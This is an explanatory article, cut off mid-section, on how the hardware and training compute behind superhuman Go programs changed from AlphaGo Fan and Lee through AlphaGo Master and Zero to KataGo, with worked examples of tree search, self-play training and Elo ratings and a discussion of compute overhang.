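# How the compute needed for superhuman Go fell, from AlphaGo to KataGo, and what that says about compute overhang

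## How a Go program chooses its moves, and how its compute is counted

Go is a board game in which two players each try to enclose more territory than the other. Go programs still played at amateur level long after a computer had beaten the world chess champion. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo ran on 48 specialised chips. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reported a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that ran on four chips and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. KataGo, an open-source program, followed two years later. It learned the game from scratch in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics cards (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). All three programs are superhuman, meaning that they can consistently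 beat the best human players in even games, though they can still lose.

The hardware needed to play at this level and the computation needed to train such a program did not fall together. Understanding how either changed requires knowing roughly what the programs compute.

### The game and its size

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. A rule called ko forbids an immediate recapture that would repeat a position. The game ends when both players pass. Players score one point for each intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus (komi), typically 7.5 points, for moving second. The player with the higher total wins.

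In principle, a program could play perfectly by tracing every line of play to its end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, which gives 250^150 possible sequences. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) puts that at roughly 10^360, compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Chess is also too large to search completely, with about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game. But chess programs could stop after a limited number of moves and score the position with a formula, and many researchers thought no workable formula of that kind existed for Go.

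### The policy and value predictions

Neural networks reduce both the depth and the breadth of the search tree. A *value network* estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop there instead of playing on to the end. A *policy network* gives every possible move a probability of being good, so the search can concentrate on a handful of moves instead of 250. The 2016 AlphaGo used separate networks, but AlphaGo Zero merged them into one network with two outputs, and KataGo kept that design. In AlphaGo Zero, the policy output is 362 probabilities (361 points and the option to pass), and the value output is a single number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win).

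The network treats the board as a small image. Its basic operation is a convolution, which computes a new number for each point from that point and its immediate neighbours. AlphaGo Zero and KataGo stack convolutions in *residual blocks*, each with two convolution layers and a connection that adds the block's input to its output. Each block therefore has to learn only a correction to its input, which keeps very deep stacks trainable. The number of blocks and the number of channels (how many numbers each layer holds per point) describe the network's size. Wu models the compute for one evaluation as proportional to blocks × channels². By this estimate, a network of 20 blocks and 256 channels needs about 24 times as much compute per evaluation as one of 6 blocks and 96 channels. KataGo's main training run started with the smaller size and finished with the larger one.

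### One playout of the search

The programs combine the two predictions in a *Monte Carlo tree search*. The name goes back to older programs that judged a position by playing random games from it, a step that the 2016 AlphaGo still used alongside its value network and AlphaGo Zero dropped. The search grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. It does so one *playout* at a time:

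1. Starting at the root, the program picks the move with the highest score under the rule given below, then does the same from the resulting position, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds that position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The policy output supplies a probability for each move from there, and the value output estimates the result. If the game is already over at that point, the rules supply the result and the network has nothing to do.
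3. It carries the value back up the path to the root. Every move on the path adds one to its count and folds the value into its running average, with the sign reversed at alternate levels, since what is good for Black is bad for White.

When the playouts or the time run out, the program plays the move with the highest playout count. The count is more reliable than the average, because a move can have a high average from only two or three playouts.

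After the opponent replies, AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the tree that still applies and discards the rest. Programs can therefore also measure search size in *visits*, the number of playouts counted at a position, including those left over from earlier searches. A search to 1,600 visits may need fewer than 1,600 new playouts.

In step 1, KataGo picks the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + k · P(c) · √(total playouts) / (1 + N(c))

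V(c) is the average value of all positions the search has examined after move c. P(c) is the policy network's probability for c. N(c) is the number of playouts that have gone through c, and the sum under the square root adds up these numbers for all moves available in that position. The constant k sets the weight of exploration, and Wu uses 1.1. The second term is large for a move with a high policy probability and few playouts. It shrinks as the move receives more playouts, so the choice depends increasingly on V. AlphaGo Zero uses the same form of rule.

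In a hypothetical position with two candidate moves, the policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Every position evaluated after A scores 0.1, a slight edge, and every position evaluated after B scores 0.5, a clear one. An untried move starts at V = 0, as in AlphaGo Zero (KataGo sets the starting value slightly differently), and the initial tie goes to the move with the higher probability.

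| Playouts so far | Through A | Through B | Score of A | Score of B | Next playout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.44 | A |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.49 | B |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.77 | B |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 0.61 | 0.60 | A |

The first five playouts all go to A because the policy favors it. By then the bonus for neglected B has grown enough that the search tries it once. B returns a good value, and the next six playouts follow it. After 12 playouts B leads by seven to five. After 100 it leads by 80 to 20, and the program plays B, even though its policy network gave that move only one chance in five. The search departs from the policy when the moves' values differ. If both moves had returned the same value, the playouts would have split roughly in proportion to the policy, as Wu points out.

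### How self-play turns searches into lessons

AlphaGo Zero and KataGo use this correction as their teacher. Training starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so the first games are nonsense. The program plays both sides of each game and runs a search before every move. For each position it stores the share of playouts that each move received and, once the game is over, the winner. A training procedure then adjusts the weights so that the policy output moves towards the search's shares and the value output towards the actual result. In the AlphaGo Zero paper Silver and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

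(z − v)² − Σ π(m) · log p(m) + c · ‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v the predicted value, π(m) the search's share for move m, and p(m) the policy's probability for it. The last term penalises large weights θ, to keep the network from memorising its games. In the example above, the policy gave B 0.2 and the search gave it 0.8, so training raises the policy's probability for B. The next search to reach such a position starts with B as a favourite and can use its playouts to explore what follows. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a loop in which each round strengthens the program a little and the stronger program then plays better games to learn from. Both programs also mix random noise into the policy at the root, because the search would otherwise never try a move with a probability near zero.

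This way of learning takes a lot of compute. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 playouts a move, so a 150-move game would take up to 240,000 network evaluations and produce a single win-or-loss result. Its three-day run produced 4.9 million games, which at that length means on the order of a trillion evaluations. The weight updates in the same run processed about 1.4 billion positions, so nearly all the training compute went into playing the games.

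### Measuring strength

Go researchers report strength on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a komi of 7.5 there are no drawn scores, so the expected score is simply the chance of winning. A gap of 100 points means 64%, a gap of 400 means 91%, and a gap of 1,000 means 99.7%, or about one loss in 317 games. The formula also works backwards. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of DeepMind's method, and Wu converts that into a lead of 69 points, give or take 36. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with the exponential function in place of the power of ten. That would make a 200-point gap worth 62%, while the authors themselves give 75%, which fits the version above.)

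A rating measures a player's strength only relative to the pool of players that produced it. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because ratings from games among AlphaGo versions alone came out unrealistically high. A rating also applies to a program only at a particular search size, because the same network plays better with more playouts.

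### Three kinds of compute, and several ways to count them

*Training compute* is all the arithmetic used to produce a trained network, including the self-play games. *Playing compute*, usually called inference compute in machine learning, is what the program uses to choose moves after training. *Research compute* covers the trial runs and failed ideas that come before the final run, and published totals usually leave it out. For example, DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings using a network from a preliminary run. Wu's figure of 1.4 GPU-years for KataGo covers only the main run, which used 27 graphics cards for 19 days. He also made ten shorter *ablation* runs of about two days each, removing or replacing one component in each run to measure what it contributes.

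The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. The chips used here are GPUs (graphics processing units, built for images and well suited to neural networks) and TPUs (tensor processing units, which Google designs for neural networks). The number of chips shows how much hardware must be available at once, but not how long it runs. Four TPUs use much less compute in a game played at five seconds a move than in one with two hours on the clock. Chip-years, the number of chips multiplied by the years they run, account for time but treat all chips as equal. ELF OpenGo took about 74 GPU-years and KataGo 1.4 on the same model of GPU, so the ratio of about 50 is a meaningful comparison of their compute. DeepMind's AlphaZero, the program that followed AlphaGo Zero, took about 41 TPU-years for Go, but those figures alone don't show whether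 it used more or less arithmetic than ELF OpenGo.

The same caution applies to the most quoted series in this history, from 176 GPUs for the AlphaGo of 2015 to 48 TPUs in 2016 and four in 2017. Silver and Hassabis attribute the drop to better hardware as well as better algorithms. FLOP can be compared across chips, but hardly anyone measures them directly. Analysts have to estimate them, either from chip-years and the chips' actual speed or from the number of network evaluations and the FLOP each one takes.

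A new method's improvement can be measured as the compute it saves in reaching the old program's strength, or as the strength it adds for the same compute. One of Wu's ablations gives both figures. He removed the layers that gather information from the whole board, and with equal self-play compute the reduced program was 176 Elo points weaker. He estimates that training without those layers takes 1.6 times as long to reach the same strength. The same saving in compute yields fewer Elo points later in training, because strength rises more slowly.

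Comparing the total compute of two programs' longest training runs doesn't show how much each needed to reach a given strength. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, but DeepMind went on to train a larger network for 40 days, and most of that compute went toward strength far beyond the 2016 level. A fair comparison at equal strength must also account for the compute each program uses during play. Wu rated programs at 1,600 visits each, and he warns that this favors Leela Zero, a volunteer project whose final network had twice as many blocks as ELF's and so used more compute per visit.

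The difference matters to people who forecast AI progress. A reduction in the compute needed for the same strength shows how much existing hardware could suddenly be enough for a known capability, while a gain in strength from the same compute shows how far a developer could advance without buying new chips. Both bear on *compute overhang*, the idea that the world may already have more hardware than some future capability requires and lack only the method.

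## AlphaGo from Fan Hui to Lee Sedol, 2015 to 2016

The strongest Go programs before AlphaGo played at about amateur 5 dan. Dan grades rise with strength, and professionals have a separate, stronger scale from 1 to 9. These programs already used Monte Carlo tree search, but they evaluated positions by playing out mostly random games instead of using a value network. They could beat professionals only with a handicap of extra stones placed on the board before the game. In 2013 Crazy Stone, one of the best programs, beat the 9-dan professional Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone handicap. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, writes that the programs' level of play had stagnated for years and that experts thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

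In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by five games to nil in London. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, together with the *Nature* paper by Silver, Huang and colleagues that describes the program. DeepMind later called this version AlphaGo Fan, and the version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 AlphaGo Lee.

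### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo Fan

To train AlphaGo Fan, the team started with 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, an online Go server. They extracted about 29 million positions, each with the move the player chose, and trained a 13-layer policy network on 28 million of them to predict that move. According to McAllester's *AlphaGo* (2017), the network predicted 57.0% of moves correctly on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) puts the network's own playing strength at about amateur 3 dan.

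DeepMind then copied this network and improved the copy through self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not adapt too closely to a single opponent. After each batch of games, the training procedure moved the weights θ in the direction of

z · ∂ log p(m | s) / ∂θ

added up over the positions s and moves m in those games. Here p is the probability the policy gave to the move it played, and z is +1 if that side went on to win and −1 if it lost. Every move by the winner becomes more likely and every move by the loser less likely, including good moves in lost games. Those errors cancel out only over a very large number of games, and the method can easily fail to converge. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) suggests that this is why DeepMind started from a network that already played well.

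The self-play stage took little compute because each move needed one network evaluation and no search. A contributor to the forum thread *Paper discussion* quotes the *Nature* paper's figures of 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games, in one day on 50 GPUs. The improved policy won 80% of its games against the network it started from. Without using search, it also won 85% against Pachi, a strong open-source program that did use search, up from 11% for the original network.

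To train the value network, DeepMind generated 30 million games and took one position from each, paired with the game's result. A game lasts about 200 moves, so 150,000 games would have supplied as many positions. But neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share a result, and a network trained on whole games tended to memorise them. The value network learned to predict who would win from a given position if the self-play policy continued the game for both sides.

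The last component was a policy fast enough to play a game to its end during the search, which is called a *rollout*. This policy had a single layer that took 109,747 yes-or-no features as input, most of them recording whether a certain local pattern was present. It was also trained on human games. It predicted only 24% of the human moves in a test, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the large policy network.

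| Component | Training data | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy | 28 million positions from human games | 50 GPUs, 3 weeks |
| Self-play policy | 1.28 million games | 50 GPUs, 1 day |
| Value network | 30 million positions, one per game | 50 GPUs, 1 week |

Together these stages took 29 days on 50 GPUs, or about four GPU-years. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* list four weeks for the supervised policy and one week for the self-play policy, which would raise the total to nearly six GPU-years. The shorter times match the *Nature* paper, so they deserve more weight.

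Neither total includes the compute used to play the 30 million games for the value network. At the pace of the self-play stage, those games would have taken 50 GPUs about 23 days, adding about three GPU-years. The true figure may be lower because this step didn't update any weights. Still, generating the value network's training data may have taken more compute than training the network.

### How the search combined a value estimate with a rollout

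AlphaGo Fan's search followed the same general pattern as AlphaGo Zero's, but it evaluated new positions differently. The value network gave its estimate v. In parallel, the rollout policy played the game to its end from the same position, with a result z of +1 or −1. The search then carried a mixture of the two back up the tree:

V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) reports that AlphaGo set λ to 0.5, which gave equal weight to the value network's estimate, v, and the rollout result, z (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). If v is 0.3, the combined value V is −0.35 when the rollout ends in a loss and 0.65 when it ends in a win. A single V is unreliable, but the average settles down over many playouts. If 60% of the rollouts after a move end in wins, z averages 0.2, and with v still at 0.3 the move's value is 0.25.

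Rollouts are quick but inaccurate, because both sides play weak moves. But they reach a real final score, whereas a value network can misjudge the same kind of position every time. DeepMind tested versions with some components switched off, and Plaat concludes that each network contributed significantly to the program's strength.

The search took its move probabilities from the supervised policy, although the self-play policy beat it in four games out of five. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) attributes this to variety, because human players choose among several promising moves while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. Variety helps because a search needs alternatives to compare. Plaat still finds the choice surprising and thinks the reasons need more study. The value network worked better when trained on the self-play policy's games, and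 this was the only way that policy influenced the moves AlphaGo Fan played.

The networks ran on GPUs, and the tree search and rollouts ran on CPUs (ordinary processors). At 2 microseconds a move, a 200-move rollout takes about 0.4 milliseconds. Because the policy network was slow, the program used move probabilities from a simpler, pattern-based policy until the network's output arrived.

### How little strength the larger machine added

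The single-machine version of AlphaGo used 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. For the match against Fan Hui, DeepMind spread the search over many machines with a total of 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Silver, Huang and colleagues rated the program on eight configurations, with two seconds of thinking time per move.

| Configuration | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| Single machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
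| Single machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| Single machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Distributed | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Distributed | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| Distributed | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

AlphaGo's distributed version used 176 GPUs, 22 times as many as the 8 in the single-machine version, and 25 times as many CPUs. It was rated 250 Elo points higher, which implies it would win 81% of games against the single-machine version. It won 77%, which corresponds to a gap of 210 points. Each doubling of the GPUs in this range therefore added about 50 points. Adding a second GPU to the single machine raised its rating far more, by 557 points, probably because one GPU was too slow for 48 CPUs.

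These figures measure hardware rather than search size. A search spread over many machines loses some efficiency because it has to start new playouts before earlier ones have returned results.

Even so, AlphaGo Fan did not need 176 GPUs to be far ahead of every other program, which matters when that number is used as the starting point for the later fall in hardware. The same networks on four GPUs were only 290 points weaker, and the eight-GPU machine won 499 of 500 games against other Go programs. DeepMind used 176 GPUs to gain the last 250 points or so for the match against Fan Hui. AlphaGo Fan's rank on the human scale is less certain. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* puts the full program at professional 1 to 3 dan, while Plaat reads about 5 dan from DeepMind's chart.

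### The match against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo Lee played its five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, with two hours for each side plus overtime. It ran on 48 TPUs spread over several machines. One press report at the time gave 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, the largest configuration in the table above, and that figure is still repeated. Google revealed in May 2016 that the program had used TPUs, and Silver and Hassabis give the number as 48.

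In their chart, the chips' rated power falls from over 40 kilowatts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10 for AlphaGo Lee. The amount of arithmetic didn't necessarily fall by the same factor, because Google designed the TPU for fast, low-precision calculation, with numbers as short as 8 bits, while GPUs of the time typically worked with 32 or 64.

DeepMind later rated AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, about 600 points above AlphaGo Fan, and said it could give the older version a three-stone handicap. Faster chips probably explain little of that gain, because at 50 to 60 points per doubling of hardware, 600 points would take ten or more doublings, or at least a thousand times as much hardware. Most of the gain must have come from better networks, and so from more or better training.

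AlphaGo won the first three games and the fifth. Lee had been losing the fourth game but won it after playing an unexpected move, move 78. Aja Huang of the DeepMind team later explained that the program had rated the move as unlikely and then failed to find the right continuation. The policy predictions reduce the computation the search needs, but they can also cause it to miss a strong move that looks improbable. More hardware only partly fixes this.

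### The parts that AlphaGo Zero dropped

Silver and Hassabis list separate networks, rollouts and hand-made inputs as features of these early versions that AlphaGo Zero did not use. A program with separate policy and value networks must run two large networks to get both predictions for a position, while a shared network produces both in one run. AlphaGo Lee still had separate policy and value networks, according to Okun's report on a 2017 talk by David Silver, the project's lead researcher. Rollouts required a rollout policy with its own pattern features and a second set of processors alongside the GPUs.

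The hand-made inputs to the large networks described each point of the board in 48 layers of numbers. Besides the stones, these covered features such as how many empty points adjoin a group, how many stones a move would capture, and whether a ladder (a long forced sequence of threatened captures) would succeed. Someone who knew Go had to choose these features, and the program had to compute them for every position. By McAllester's figures, they improved move prediction only from 55.7% to 57.0%. But he adds that small improvements in prediction lead to large improvements in the chance of winning, so the features may well have been worth including in 2016.

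### What DeepMind has not published about AlphaGo Lee's training

The *Nature* paper appeared before the match in Seoul, and AlphaGo Lee never got its own full paper. The AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues describes it in a few lines. AlphaGo Lee's value network learned from fast games played by AlphaGo itself, instead of games between policy networks, and the team repeated this several times. Its networks were also larger, with 256 channels per layer. The version that played Fan Hui had 192, according to *Neural Networks for Chess*. Since compute grows with the square of the number of channels, each evaluation would have needed about 1.8 times as much.

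The training took "several months", but DeepMind has not said how many chips it used, how many games AlphaGo played, or how long each stage took. The number of playouts per move matters most, because searching during self-play multiplies the compute needed for each game. AlphaGo Lee could therefore have taken many times the compute of AlphaGo Fan. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* lists two later versions, from 2017, as the first models trained on more than 10^23 FLOP, which gives a rough ceiling for AlphaGo Lee.

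Plaat compares those several months with the 36 hours AlphaGo Zero took to overtake AlphaGo Lee. The comparison covers only elapsed time, so without a chip count for the earlier program, it can't show which program needed less training compute to reach the same strength.

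## AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, 2017: less hardware to play, more compute to train

Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a new version of AlphaGo, which DeepMind calls AlphaGo Master, won 60 games in a row against top professionals while playing anonymously online as "Master". In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) reports that Ke opened the first game with a corner placement that is rare among human players but common in AlphaGo's play. He lost by half a point, but the game was probably less close than that. Professionals at the event told Okun that AlphaGo tends to ease off when it is ahead.

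Master never got its own paper either. The AlphaGo Zero paper of October 2017 describes it briefly. Master had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and tree search as AlphaGo Zero, but it kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made inputs and rollouts, and its training began with human games. Silver may have left out this starting point when he said in Wuzhen that Master learned entirely from games played by earlier AlphaGo versions.

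DeepMind rated Master at 4,858, 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. At that gap, the older program would win about one game in 630. Silver put the difference at three handicap stones, but cautioned that a handicap measured between programs may not carry over to games between people.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the rollouts and nearly all the hand-made inputs. Its network takes 17 layers of numbers as input, compared with 48 for AlphaGo Fan's networks. Eight mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, eight do the same for the opponent, and one gives the colour to move. The network needs the history because the ko rule forbids some repetitions, and the colour because White receives komi.

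AlphaGo Zero still started with the rules of Go, a scoring method and the fact that a rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original, but it had no advice about good play. Earlier programs all had a built-in rule against filling in their own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive), because doing so is nearly always a blunder. Zero had no such rule and had to learn to avoid the mistake by losing games.

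Training consisted of three parallel processes. The first played games in batches of 25,000, using the best network so far. For the first 30 moves of each game, it chose moves at random in proportion to their playouts, so that the games would differ. After that, it chose the move with the most playouts. The policy at the root of each search was 75% network output and 25% random noise. To save compute, the program resigned hopeless games, but it played 10% of games to the end to check that fewer than 5% of its resignations were in games it could have won.

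The second process adjusted the weights, using positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. It minimised the three-part loss given earlier, with equal weight on the value and policy terms. In the two-move example, the policy gave A 0.8 and B 0.2, while the search gave them 0.2 and 0.8. If the network had valued the position at 0.3 and the player to move went on to win, the value term would be (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. The policy term is −(0.2 · ln 0.8 + 0.8 · ln 0.2), or 1.33. It reaches its minimum of 0.50 when the policy matches the search.

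AlphaGo Zero's policy output learns from the search's move preferences, and only its value output learns from the game's result. A move that the search preferred therefore becomes more likely even if the player later lost, unlike in AlphaGo Fan's self-play stage. Each position gives the policy a target for all the legal moves, whereas the older method got only one noisy signal from a whole game, its result.

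Silver and colleagues call this a form of *policy iteration*, a classic method that alternates between estimating how well the current policy does and improving it. Here the games provide the estimates, and the search improves the policy.

The third process decided which network would generate the self-play games. After every 1,000 weight updates, the new network played 400 games against the current best, with 1,600 playouts a move on each side. It took over only if it won more than 55%. A network only as strong as the current best would pass about 2% of the time, so few would take over by luck alone. A 55% win rate corresponds to an advantage of 35 Elo points. The three-day run had 700,000 updates and so about 700 candidates. Their test games would add 280,000, or about 6%, to the 4.9 million self-play games.

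DeepMind reports that AlphaGo Zero progressed smoothly through self-play from random weights, although many researchers had expected such training to be unstable, with the program cycling through the same strategies or forgetting what it had learned. When asked about this on Reddit, Silver contrasted Zero's approach with methods such as policy gradient, which AlphaGo Fan had used in its self-play stage.

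AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from humans. After three hours of training it chased captures like a beginner, and by 19 hours it used the basics of life and death and territory. It learned ladders much later, although human beginners learn them early and AlphaGo Fan had received them as a ready-made input.

To test how useful human games were, DeepMind trained an identical network to predict human moves in games from the KGS server. This network played better at first, but the self-taught one surpassed it within the first 24 hours of training. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, though it predicted fewer of the professionals' moves (49.0% against 54.3%). Because the human-trained network only imitated people, the comparison can't show whether human games would have helped as a starting point for self-play, which is how Master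 used them.

### Two runs and two matches

| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Weight updates, 2,048 positions each | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Earlier version passed | AlphaGo Lee, after 36 hours | AlphaGo Master, by day 21 |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The 36-hour figure comes from a rating curve based on games in which versions of Zero had 0.4 seconds per move. Zero played its match against AlphaGo Lee after 72 hours of training, under the same conditions as the Seoul match.

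A score of 100–0 sets only a lower limit on the difference in strength. A player with a 97% chance of winning each game would sweep 100 games about one time in 20, so the gap was very probably at least 600 Elo points.

For the second run, DeepMind started from random weights with a network twice as deep. It reached Master's level on day 21, according to bit-tech. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, which was 327 points above Master's. That gap predicts 87 wins in 100 games against Master, close to the 89 it won.

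This match doesn't show how much Zero gained from training without human games, because the paper gives neither the number of blocks in Master's network nor the length of its training. Zero's lead could come from a larger network, a longer run, the absence of human games, or a mix of these. Master, which still used human games, gained 1,119 points over AlphaGo Lee, and Zero's longest run added less than a third of that.

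### What the network's architecture contributed

AlphaGo Lee had two separate networks, each a plain stack of 12 convolution layers. AlphaGo Zero had one residual network with two outputs. DeepMind tested the two changes separately by building all four combinations and training each with the same loss on the last 2 million games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero. Each network then played with Zero's search at five seconds a move.

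| | Two separate networks | One network, two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutions, 12 layers | AlphaGo Lee's design | Tested |
| Residual, 20 blocks | Tested | AlphaGo Zero's design |

Residual networks improved playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. The games, the loss and the search were the same throughout, so neither gain can come from better training data or a better learning algorithm. No other published experiment from the AlphaGo project isolates the effect of architecture so well.

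The first gain mixes two changes. A tower of 20 residual blocks has 39 convolution layers, so the residual networks were also more than three times as deep as the plain ones. The test had no 12-layer residual network to separate the effect of depth from that of the residual design. But the deeper network takes longer to run, so it gained the 600 points despite getting fewer playouts in the fixed five seconds of thinking time.

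By contrast, the joined network could evaluate roughly twice as many positions in the same time, because it produces both predictions in one pass. Silver and colleagues attribute part of the gain to this speed, but they give more weight to the network having to learn features useful for both predictions, which makes it less likely to memorise its training data. Its move predictions became slightly less accurate and its value predictions more accurate. AlphaGo Fan's hardware tests are consistent with their explanation. Doubling the chips in those tests added about 50 points, far short of 600, although a program with better networks may gain more from each doubling.

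The experiment measures strength after training on a fixed set of games. During self-play, a better network also produces better training games, so the architecture's effect on a full run could have been larger. DeepMind did not publish a full run with the old architecture.

### From 48 TPUs to four

DeepMind rated all four AlphaGo versions in a tournament at five seconds a move.

| Program | Playing hardware | Elo | Networks | Rollouts |
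|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | Separate, plain | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | Separate, plain | Yes |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | Joined, residual | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | Joined, residual | No |

Master kept its rollouts and still ran on four TPUs, so the lack of rollouts is a weak explanation for AlphaGo Zero's modest hardware, though accounts often give it as a reason. In AlphaGo Fan, the rollouts ran on ordinary processors, so removing them would not have freed many of the specialised chips. Dropping them did make AlphaGo Zero simpler.

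Evaluating a position took about 1.6 times as much arithmetic in the 20-block AlphaGo Zero as in AlphaGo Lee, and about 3.3 times as much in the 40-block version, because Zero's network had more layers. AlphaGo Lee's two networks had 24 convolution layers between them and the 20-block Zero had 39, all with 256 channels.

Zero saved compute by searching far fewer positions. During training it made 1,600 playouts in about 0.4 seconds, or 4,000 a second. According to Okun's report of Silver's talk, AlphaGo Lee studied about 100,000 moves a second, 25 times as many. The chip counts give a similar ratio. Zero used a twelfth of the chips and did 1.6 times the work per position, so it should have run at about a twentieth of AlphaGo Lee's speed. Both calculations are rough, since "moves studied" may not mean exactly the same as playouts.

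Better predictions made up for the smaller search. Zero's training pushed the policy towards what a 1,600-playout search had found, so each new search could begin near where earlier ones had ended. Even without search, the 40-block network was rated 3,055, close to the rating of the complete AlphaGo Fan system on 176 GPUs.

Newer chips are the remaining possible explanation, but DeepMind's statements about them conflict. The Future of Go Summit's press release *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game* (May 2017) announced that Master ran on a single TPU machine with the chip Google had presented a week earlier. The news report *AlphaGo defeats Go world champion in China* confirms that this was the second-generation TPU. AlphaGo Lee had used the previous generation. A second release from the summit (2017) said the new chip made the "leap in efficiency" possible.

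The evidence suggests that AlphaGo Zero played on first-generation TPUs. The 2017 paper cites Google's study of that chip when it mentions the four TPUs. DeepMind's December 2018 announcement, *AlphaZero*, says AlphaGo Zero used four first-generation TPUs and 44 CPU cores in its matches against AlphaZero, and that each program ran on the hardware it was designed for. If AlphaGo Zero also used first-generation TPUs against AlphaGo Lee, then both programs ran on the same kind of chip, and newer hardware explains none of the twelvefold reduction.

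Even for Master, the faster chip can explain only a small part of the fall in the number of chips. TOP500's *Google Reveals Major Upgrade and Expanded Role for TPU* gives 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the first TPU, and 11.52 petaflops for a group of 64 second-generation units, or 180 trillion operations a second each. On paper the second generation was at most about twice as fast, though the two figures are for arithmetic of different precision. The number of chips fell by a factor of 12.

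The summit's releases also state that Master used ten times less computing power than the version that played Lee Sedol. This figure probably compares the number of chips, not the amount of arithmetic. In *AlphaGo Retiring Only From The Public, Not From Research*, a Go player posting as pookpooi relayed Silver's remark that the single machine held four TPUs and concluded that the "ten times" came from this. (Okun's report says one TPU, but it seems to confuse the machine with the chip.)

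DeepMind never quantified how much of the fall in power use came from hardware and how much from algorithms. In an October 2017 chart caption, Silver and Hassabis attributed it to "hardware gains and more recently algorithmic advances". The move from GPUs to TPUs did come first, and the fall from 48 TPUs to four followed the new network and learning method. They also credited the algorithmic change with making Zero so much more powerful and efficient. The chip got more credit in the May press releases, but Google had just announced it and had an obvious interest in promoting it.

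Using only four chips was also partly a choice. Silver and colleagues note that they could have spread AlphaGo Zero over many machines but preferred the simplest search. AlphaGo Lee might have played nearly as well on fewer chips. If its rating changed with hardware as AlphaGo Fan's did, cutting it from 48 chips to four would have lowered its rating by around 200 points, though DeepMind published no such test. That is small beside the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master, so at equal strength the reduction in playing hardware was probably much larger than twelvefold.

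### Training compute rose

DeepMind used far more compute to train AlphaGo Zero than its published figures show for AlphaGo Fan, the last version whose training it had described in detail.

AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs to play, but Scientific American wrote that its training "involved four TPUs". Readers who combine that figure with the three days of training get the impression that Zero took very little compute to train. The same two figures appear close together in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), part of an exchange between the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI could advance.

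DeepMind reported using 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers for the weight updates, but it didn't report the hardware for self-play, which used nearly all the compute. The University of Alberta's *what we don't know*, a page for a course on game programs, lists the number and type of training machines among the open questions.

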